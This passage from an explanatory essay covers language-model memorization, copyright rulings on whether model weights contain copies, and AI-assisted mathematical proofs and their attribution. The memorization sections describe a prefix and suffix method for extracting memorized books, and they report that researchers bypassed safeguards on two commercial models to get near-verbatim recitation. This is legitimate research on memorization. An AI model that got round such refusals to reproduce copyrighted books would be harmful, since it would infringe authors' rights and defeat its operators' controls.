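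Looking inside the model could eventually make these repeated runs unnecessary. The shift in attention that Farahani and colleagues observed is a promising way to tell which source an answer came from, but they studied only single-token answers from models with one or two billion weights. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the models' preferences layer by layer and found that the remembered and supplied answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. Their method shows where in the network the model starts to favor one answer, but it can't show which source the model used if both agree.

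## Copies in the weights: extraction experiments and court rulings

The clearest kind of stored answer is a page of a novel that a model writes out word for word with no document in its prompt, because the page must have come from the model's weights. Whether the weights contain a copy of the novel is also a legal question, because copyright protects an author's wording, though not the facts it conveys. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Courts in England and Germany have given opposite answers on whether a model's weights contain copies.

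### How much of a book comes back

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training.

1. A program takes a stretch of 100 tokens from the book and splits it in half.
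2. It gives the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and calculates the probability that the model would continue with exactly the other 50, the suffix.
3. It moves ten characters forward and repeats this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 such tests.

The probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reproduce the suffix only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

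To check whether chance could produce such figures, they ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Meta trained Llama 3.1. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close. In one novel, even with longer prefixes, only one of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability as high as one in ten quadrillion. With an ideal code, a decoder that has the model needs at most 10 more bits to recover an extracted suffix, but more than 53 for all but one of the new novel's ordinary passages.

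For two books, the table shows the percentage of the text that lies in a suffix the models reproduced with at least the given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
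| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce all of George Orwell's *1984* in 50-token pieces. But it reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and for most of the 200 books the extracted suffixes covered less than 2% of the text. Such averages are little help to a court, which has to decide about a particular book, but companies defending copyright suits have cited them to argue that memorization is a rare bug.

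This test repeatedly gives the model the correct text, so it doesn't show that someone without the book could extract it. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter*'s opening chapter and had it continue without random sampling. The model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, so someone who didn't have the novel could have obtained a copy from the weights.

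### Why some books and not others

Books3 contains both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't fully explain why a model memorizes it. Cooper and colleagues say the reasons aren't fully understood, but repetition is the main suspected cause. Each time a passage recurs in training, it pushes the weights toward the same continuation. People quote famous novels all over the web, where whole pirated copies may also circulate.

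Some of the best evidence comes from Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only four small parts, all widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The finding also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result that models store more when facts recur more often. But nobody counted how often each of the 200 books appeared in training, so the link between a book's popularity and its extraction remains an inference.

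Model size also affects memorization. Llama 3.1 8B memorized much less than the 70B version. But Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B and reproduced far less of *Harry Potter*, which suggests that what a model is trained on, and how often, can matter more than how many weights it has. A model can't store its entire training collection, but it has ample room for texts that appear often. *The Great Gatsby* would take up about 22 kilobytes if it were compressed as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia.

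Memorization is uneven even within a book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced more of Coates's book when given longer prefixes, as one would expect if some passages were stored but hard to recall. Even with an 800-token prefix, it failed to reproduce some passages. A failed extraction is weaker evidence that a passage wasn't memorized than a successful one is that it was, because another prompt might have worked.

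### Books from commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, using books most of which Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized. The researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, had it continue, and counted only long, nearly word-for-word matches with the book.

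In the best run for each model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, xAI's Grok 3 70.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 4.0%. Gemini and Grok complied with the request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, two of them out of copyright. But most runs on the study's eleven copyrighted books reproduced 10% or less.

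The runs used different settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal reflects what the company allows the model to write, so the rest of the book could still be in the weights. All four models have since been superseded, and newer ones may differ in training and safeguards.

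### An English ruling on an image model

Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of photographs scraped from Getty's websites. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model.

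*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) summarizes the judgment of 4 November 2025, in which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the law on importing infringing articles covers software. But she held that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns and features learned in training. She reasoned that a model can be an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy, even a temporary one.

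That finding is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. The law firm William Fry points out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stores its photographs. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if done in the UK, and that this made the model an infringing copy wherever it was made. Getty had also dropped its claims about copied outputs, so the judge wasn't deciding between rival extraction experiments.

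### German rulings on lyrics and songs

A week later, in a case about song lyrics in ChatGPT, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters in Germany. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the court's theory that a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. The court treated the lyrics in the weights as one reproduction and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as another.

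On 31 July 2026, the same court applied similar reasoning to music. GEMA had sued the American company Suno, whose model generates songs, over six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on these works, and the court found that the model reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts.

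According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its weights held only mathematical patterns and had no room for even 1% of the training data. It blamed any resemblance to the songs on GEMA, which had entered 338 prompts with their full lyrics. The court answered that a model has memorized a work if its weights retain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns and correlations that a model normally extracts. The copy needn't be exact, because audio models discard detail by design.

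Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web supports GEMA here. Such a JPEG may be a poor substitute for the web, but it is a copy of a kind, just as an MP3 of "Daddy Cool" is a copy of the recording even though the format discards detail.

Suno's argument about capacity concerns average memorization, so it doesn't rule out memorization of particular works. Llama 3.1 70B memorized the whole of *1984*, even though it reproduced only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages. Suno's objection about prompts is stronger, because a model can repeat words from its prompt without having stored them in its weights. But the law firm Reed Smith notes that the lyrics weren't at issue in this case, and lyrics in a prompt don't contain the melody.

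### Appeals and the EU's highest court

Higher courts may still change all three results. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports Getty's argument that an "infringing copy" doesn't require anyone to have made an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, Getty could win without any court finding that the weights contain its photographs.

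*GEMA v OpenAI* was also under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The Suno judgment wasn't final when the court delivered it, and Suno could appeal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for Germany and the other member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot had used for its answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the judges reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In case they disagree, he added that EU law generally permits training under an exception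 for text and data mining.

Szpunar advises the court to focus on retrieval. Retrieval may infringe the publisher's right if Gemini got around a paywall, for example, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating only the facts doesn't infringe it. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow his advice, they will say little about weights in their judgment.

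The Munich court held in the Suno case that the mining exception doesn't cover memorized works. This may be compatible with Szpunar's view, since a developer can copy a text to analyze it without keeping it afterward. But a developer can't reliably tell in advance which works a model will memorize.

### Form and recovery

The English ruling depended on the form in which the weights hold information, and the German rulings on whether the work can be recovered from them. Neither court has considered Llama 3.1 70B and *1984*, but the two tests would probably give different results. Under the English test, the weights would not contain a copy, because no part of them reads as Orwell's text. Under the German test they would, because the model can reproduce every page. The same weights would contain no copy of *Sandman Slim* under either test.

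A strict test of form would exclude too much, including compressed files. Someone who inspects a compressed novel without the decoder can't tell that it is a novel, even if the decoder would recover every word. The better argument for the English view is that a compressed file exists to give back one particular work, while training spreads every text across the same weights. A comment published by IE-Forum compares training to a person reading a book in one country and reciting it in another. The comparison is weaker for open models, because anyone can download and run their weights, which nobody can do with a reader's memory.

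The test of recovery needs a threshold. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so the question is how many attempts it may take and how much of the work the user may supply. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% as scientific evidence of memorization and accept that the law may need a different bar, because a work that takes thousands of prompts to reproduce once may pose little practical risk. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits.)

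Safeguards make the threshold harder to apply. If GPT-4.1's weights contain the rest of *Harry Potter*, they contain it whether or not the service refuses to continue the text. Under a test based on normal use, the same weights could count as a copy if a company releases them for download but not if it keeps them behind a filter. That might be sensible if the aim is to protect book sales, but whether the weights count as a copy would then depend more on the service than on the file.

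Under either test, a finding applies to only one work, and a model that can recite *1984* contains no list of the books it can recite. A database owner can search for a title, but Cooper and colleagues had to obtain each book and feed it to the model piece by piece to find out how much of it the model had memorized.

According to PPC Land, the Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works as parameters or other data structures in the model, and to stop offering that model in Germany. Six DELETE commands would remove the works from a database, but removing them from a model is harder. A filter could block the songs but would leave the weights unchanged, and most unlearning methods suppress knowledge more than they remove it. The reliable way to comply is to retrain the model without the songs.

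## Telling a recalled solution from a new one

Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's output with *1984* word for word and showed that the model had memorized the book. Mathematical solutions are harder to trace, because a model can reuse the idea of a proof without repeating any of its words. Mathematics is still a good field for testing whether models return only what their makers put in, because experts and software can check whether a proof is right, and anyone can search for an earlier publication of it.

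### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered across papers and letters. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the site's "open" label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. In database terms, this is a missing record under the open-world assumption, so a solution may well exist.

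In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. OpenAI announced the ten full solutions, all of which mathematicians had already published.

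That December, two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of open problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, describing it as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-writing system called Aristotle found a counterexample for problem 397, but that problem also turned out to have an earlier solution. It was a variant of one set in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

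On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, but Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently that of the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

### Seven hundred open problems

In a more systematic test in December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

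1. Aletheia wrote solutions and checked them in ordinary mathematical language. It marked 212 as potentially correct.
2. Mathematicians, most of them from other fields, quickly discarded wrong solutions and left 27 for closer study.
3. Specialists checked these and searched for earlier solutions, consulting outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct one was new.

The team could grade 200 of the 212 solutions, and 137 of those were wrong. Another 50 were correct but answered a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. The remaining 13 answered the intended problem.

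| Result | Problems | Earlier solution |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem | 652, 1051 | None found |
| Solved one part | 654, 935, 1040 | None found |
| Rediscovered a solution | 397, 659, 1089 | In print, but Aletheia seems to have worked out its own |
| Found a solution in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | In print, and Aletheia identified it |

Eight of the 13 solutions were already in print. As many as nine had seemed new before the final literature search, and the number of apparently new ones may have fallen again since. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, and Quanta Magazine both put it at four. The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the mathematics. The published solution to problem 1089, for instance, is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question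 from Erdős.

The three rediscoveries are the hardest to classify. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't taken these solutions directly from the literature. But Aletheia could still have learned them in pretraining, perhaps through an intermediate source, which the logs wouldn't show. The team calls this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces what it absorbed from the literature without credit. Even for the solutions with no known predecessor, they consider it highly plausible that someone found them years ago and didn't think them worth publishing. They don't think any of the five is worth a research paper by itself.

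### Results that weren't there to find

For a famous problem, the lack of a known solution is much better evidence that none has been published. So many mathematicians follow the Riemann hypothesis that they would almost certainly have noticed a published proof, so the closed-world assumption is reasonable. AI systems settled several such problems in 2026.

In 1946, Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't exceed $n^{1+o(1)}$, so it grows only slightly faster than $n$. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so most of the model's training text on the subject presumably supported the wrong answer.

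In August, three people assisted by Claude announced Hadamard matrices of twelve sizes for which nobody had known one. A Hadamard matrix $H$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and satisfies

$$HH^{\top} = nI,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Anyone can check one by multiplying it out. The smallest of the new ones has 668 rows. It had been the smallest missing case since 2005, when mathematicians constructed one with 428.

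The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones, have a real part of exactly ½. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a known lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy it. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude.

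No training text could have contained this proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had checked it with several proof checkers by the next day. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

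### Why a proof is a derived answer

"Follows from" has an exact meaning in a formal proof, unlike in ordinary prose. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof line by line. The axioms and definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis are in textbooks that models learn from, so the theorem is a derived answer in the strictest sense, like the row that joins Dallas to Austin.

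A proof is harder to find than the answer to a database query. The query specifies which tables to join and on which columns, but nothing specifies which steps lead from the axioms to a theorem. In principle, a program could run the proof checker on every possible text in order of length, but with an alphabet of 100 characters there are $100^{50} = 10^{100}$ texts of 50 characters. A system that finds a long proof must choose well among possible steps, which the checker can't do.

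A checked proof also resembles the witness for a joined row, because it identifies every premise that the conclusion needs. It doesn't show where the ideas came from or whether they are new. The proof checker Lean accepts proofs of old and new theorems in the same way. Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic, this took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

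The checker also certifies only the formal statement it receives. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time. Liu notes that critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. Feng and colleagues' 50 answers that correctly solved problems other than the intended ones show that the same difficulty arises without Lean.

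### What the weights contribute

These proofs depend on thinking and checking as well as the model's weights, so they don't show what a model can retrieve from its weights in a single pass. The weights supply definitions, known theorems and methods, and some indication of which method might suit a problem. Thinking lets the model build on intermediate results, and checking removes many failed attempts. Aletheia had all three, yet only 13 of its 700 attempts correctly answered the intended question, and people had to pick those out.

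Liu compares models working alone with the same or similar models inside a proving system. In one such system, Rethlas, one part writes proofs and another checks them for errors, and the process repeats. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas running GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known result, the Hartshorne conjecture, even with an expert guiding it. The same model found one in 20 hours without human guidance when it ran inside Pharos, a system that coordinates many agents.

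The weights in the Astra comparison were the same, so the difference came from how the work was organized. But Liu helped develop these systems and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often such systems help. The model's contribution is also still necessary, since a loop that discards bad proofs succeeds only if the model eventually produces a good one.

Developers also choose which problems to attempt and which results to publish. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. It had not verified about half of the manuscripts. Within days, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14.

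The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was partly human work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right analogous one. Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge knew. The proof therefore shows what a model can do with an expert, long reasoning and a proof checker. Chollet's claim that models can't work out new methods on their own doesn't directly cover that case.

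### Known methods in new combinations

A sceptic can accept that these proofs are new and still hold that models only recombine what they have read, and a good deal of evidence supports that view. In October, OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker result that rules out zeros with a real part above ⅞. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

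*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examined 38 groups of manuscripts from the October release to see which devices in the proofs were new. Many were new combinations of established tools. The proofs also repeatedly applied existing theorems in settings where nobody seemed to have used them. One used a 1983 result on maps without approximate fixed points in a question about infinite groups. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the frameworks that reshape whole fields.

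Some devices did seem new, including the main ones in the proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable over the rational numbers and in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation. These grades are provisional because AI systems did the initial reading and searched for precedents, and "new" means only that they found none. Given Feng and colleagues' experience, some of the grades will probably change.

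Mathematicians also work largely by combining known methods. Experts' reactions are evidence against the stronger objection, that models find only combinations close to ones they have seen. For the unit distance problem, the model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Experts were also surprised that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis didn't need new concepts.

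Surprise is only indirect evidence that a solution is new, because an expert may not know an obscure source. It still helps specify in advance what counts as too far for interpolation to reach. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the strongest candidates. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on Metaculus put a solution around 2035 right before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. If interpolation can produce this proof too, it is hard to see what the theory rules out.

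### Credit for the ideas

A proof can be new and still draw on earlier work more than it acknowledges. Xie found repeated cases in the October release where a proof rediscovered earlier work without citing it. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced ten results in August, researchers in the field said some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Ideas can also reach a company through people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI started working on its Navier–Stokes proof after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this. Inspecting the model's training text wouldn't settle such a dispute.

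The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, asks them to disclose their use of AI and says credit should belong to people. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the declaration's coauthor David Holmes notes that authorship used to combine several roles, such as having the idea, taking responsibility for errors and answering questions. OpenAI now signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Gowers pointed out that the unit distance result used substantial human mathematics, but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

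A database can record the source of each fact as it is added, but someone has to reconstruct the sources of a model's proof afterward. Feng and colleagues therefore think people should write the papers, since only people can take responsibility for correct attributions.

### Matching output to training text

Software can do part of this reconstruction when the training text is public. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds long passages that also appear word for word in the model's training text. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds and shows the matching documents. Outsiders can't run such a search on the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models behind the proofs of 2026, because those companies keep their training text private.

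A related measure is n-gram novelty, the share of an output's $n$-word sequences that never occur in the training text:

$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences absent from the training text}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the output}}.$$

Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that text from the models they tested was less novel than human text for sequences longer than four words and more novel for shorter ones.

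The measure concerns only wording. In the sentence "Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas", each of the nine word pairs surely occurs somewhere in a large training collection, so the sentence's novelty is 0% for $n = 2$. If the full sentence never occurs there, its novelty is 100% for $n = 10$. Neither figure shows that the answer combines two old facts.

A lack of matching text doesn't prove that a solution is new, because the model may have changed the notation, translated the argument from another language or taken a special case of a more general theorem. A Lean proof of problem 397 would share almost no wording with a solution to the olympiad problem, even if both used the same idea. A match doesn't prove copying either, since mathematicians use many stock phrases. Influence functions can detect documents that affected an answer without sharing its wording, but they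 give only estimates and require access to the training text.

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this in a challenge called First Proof, using ten problems they had solved in their current research. According to Liu, experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The organizers had tested the problems on language models beforehand to check that the answers weren't in the training data. But a partial proof of one problem soon turned up online. Scientific American reports that Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem, had overlooked the proof on his own website, and that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had kept a copy.
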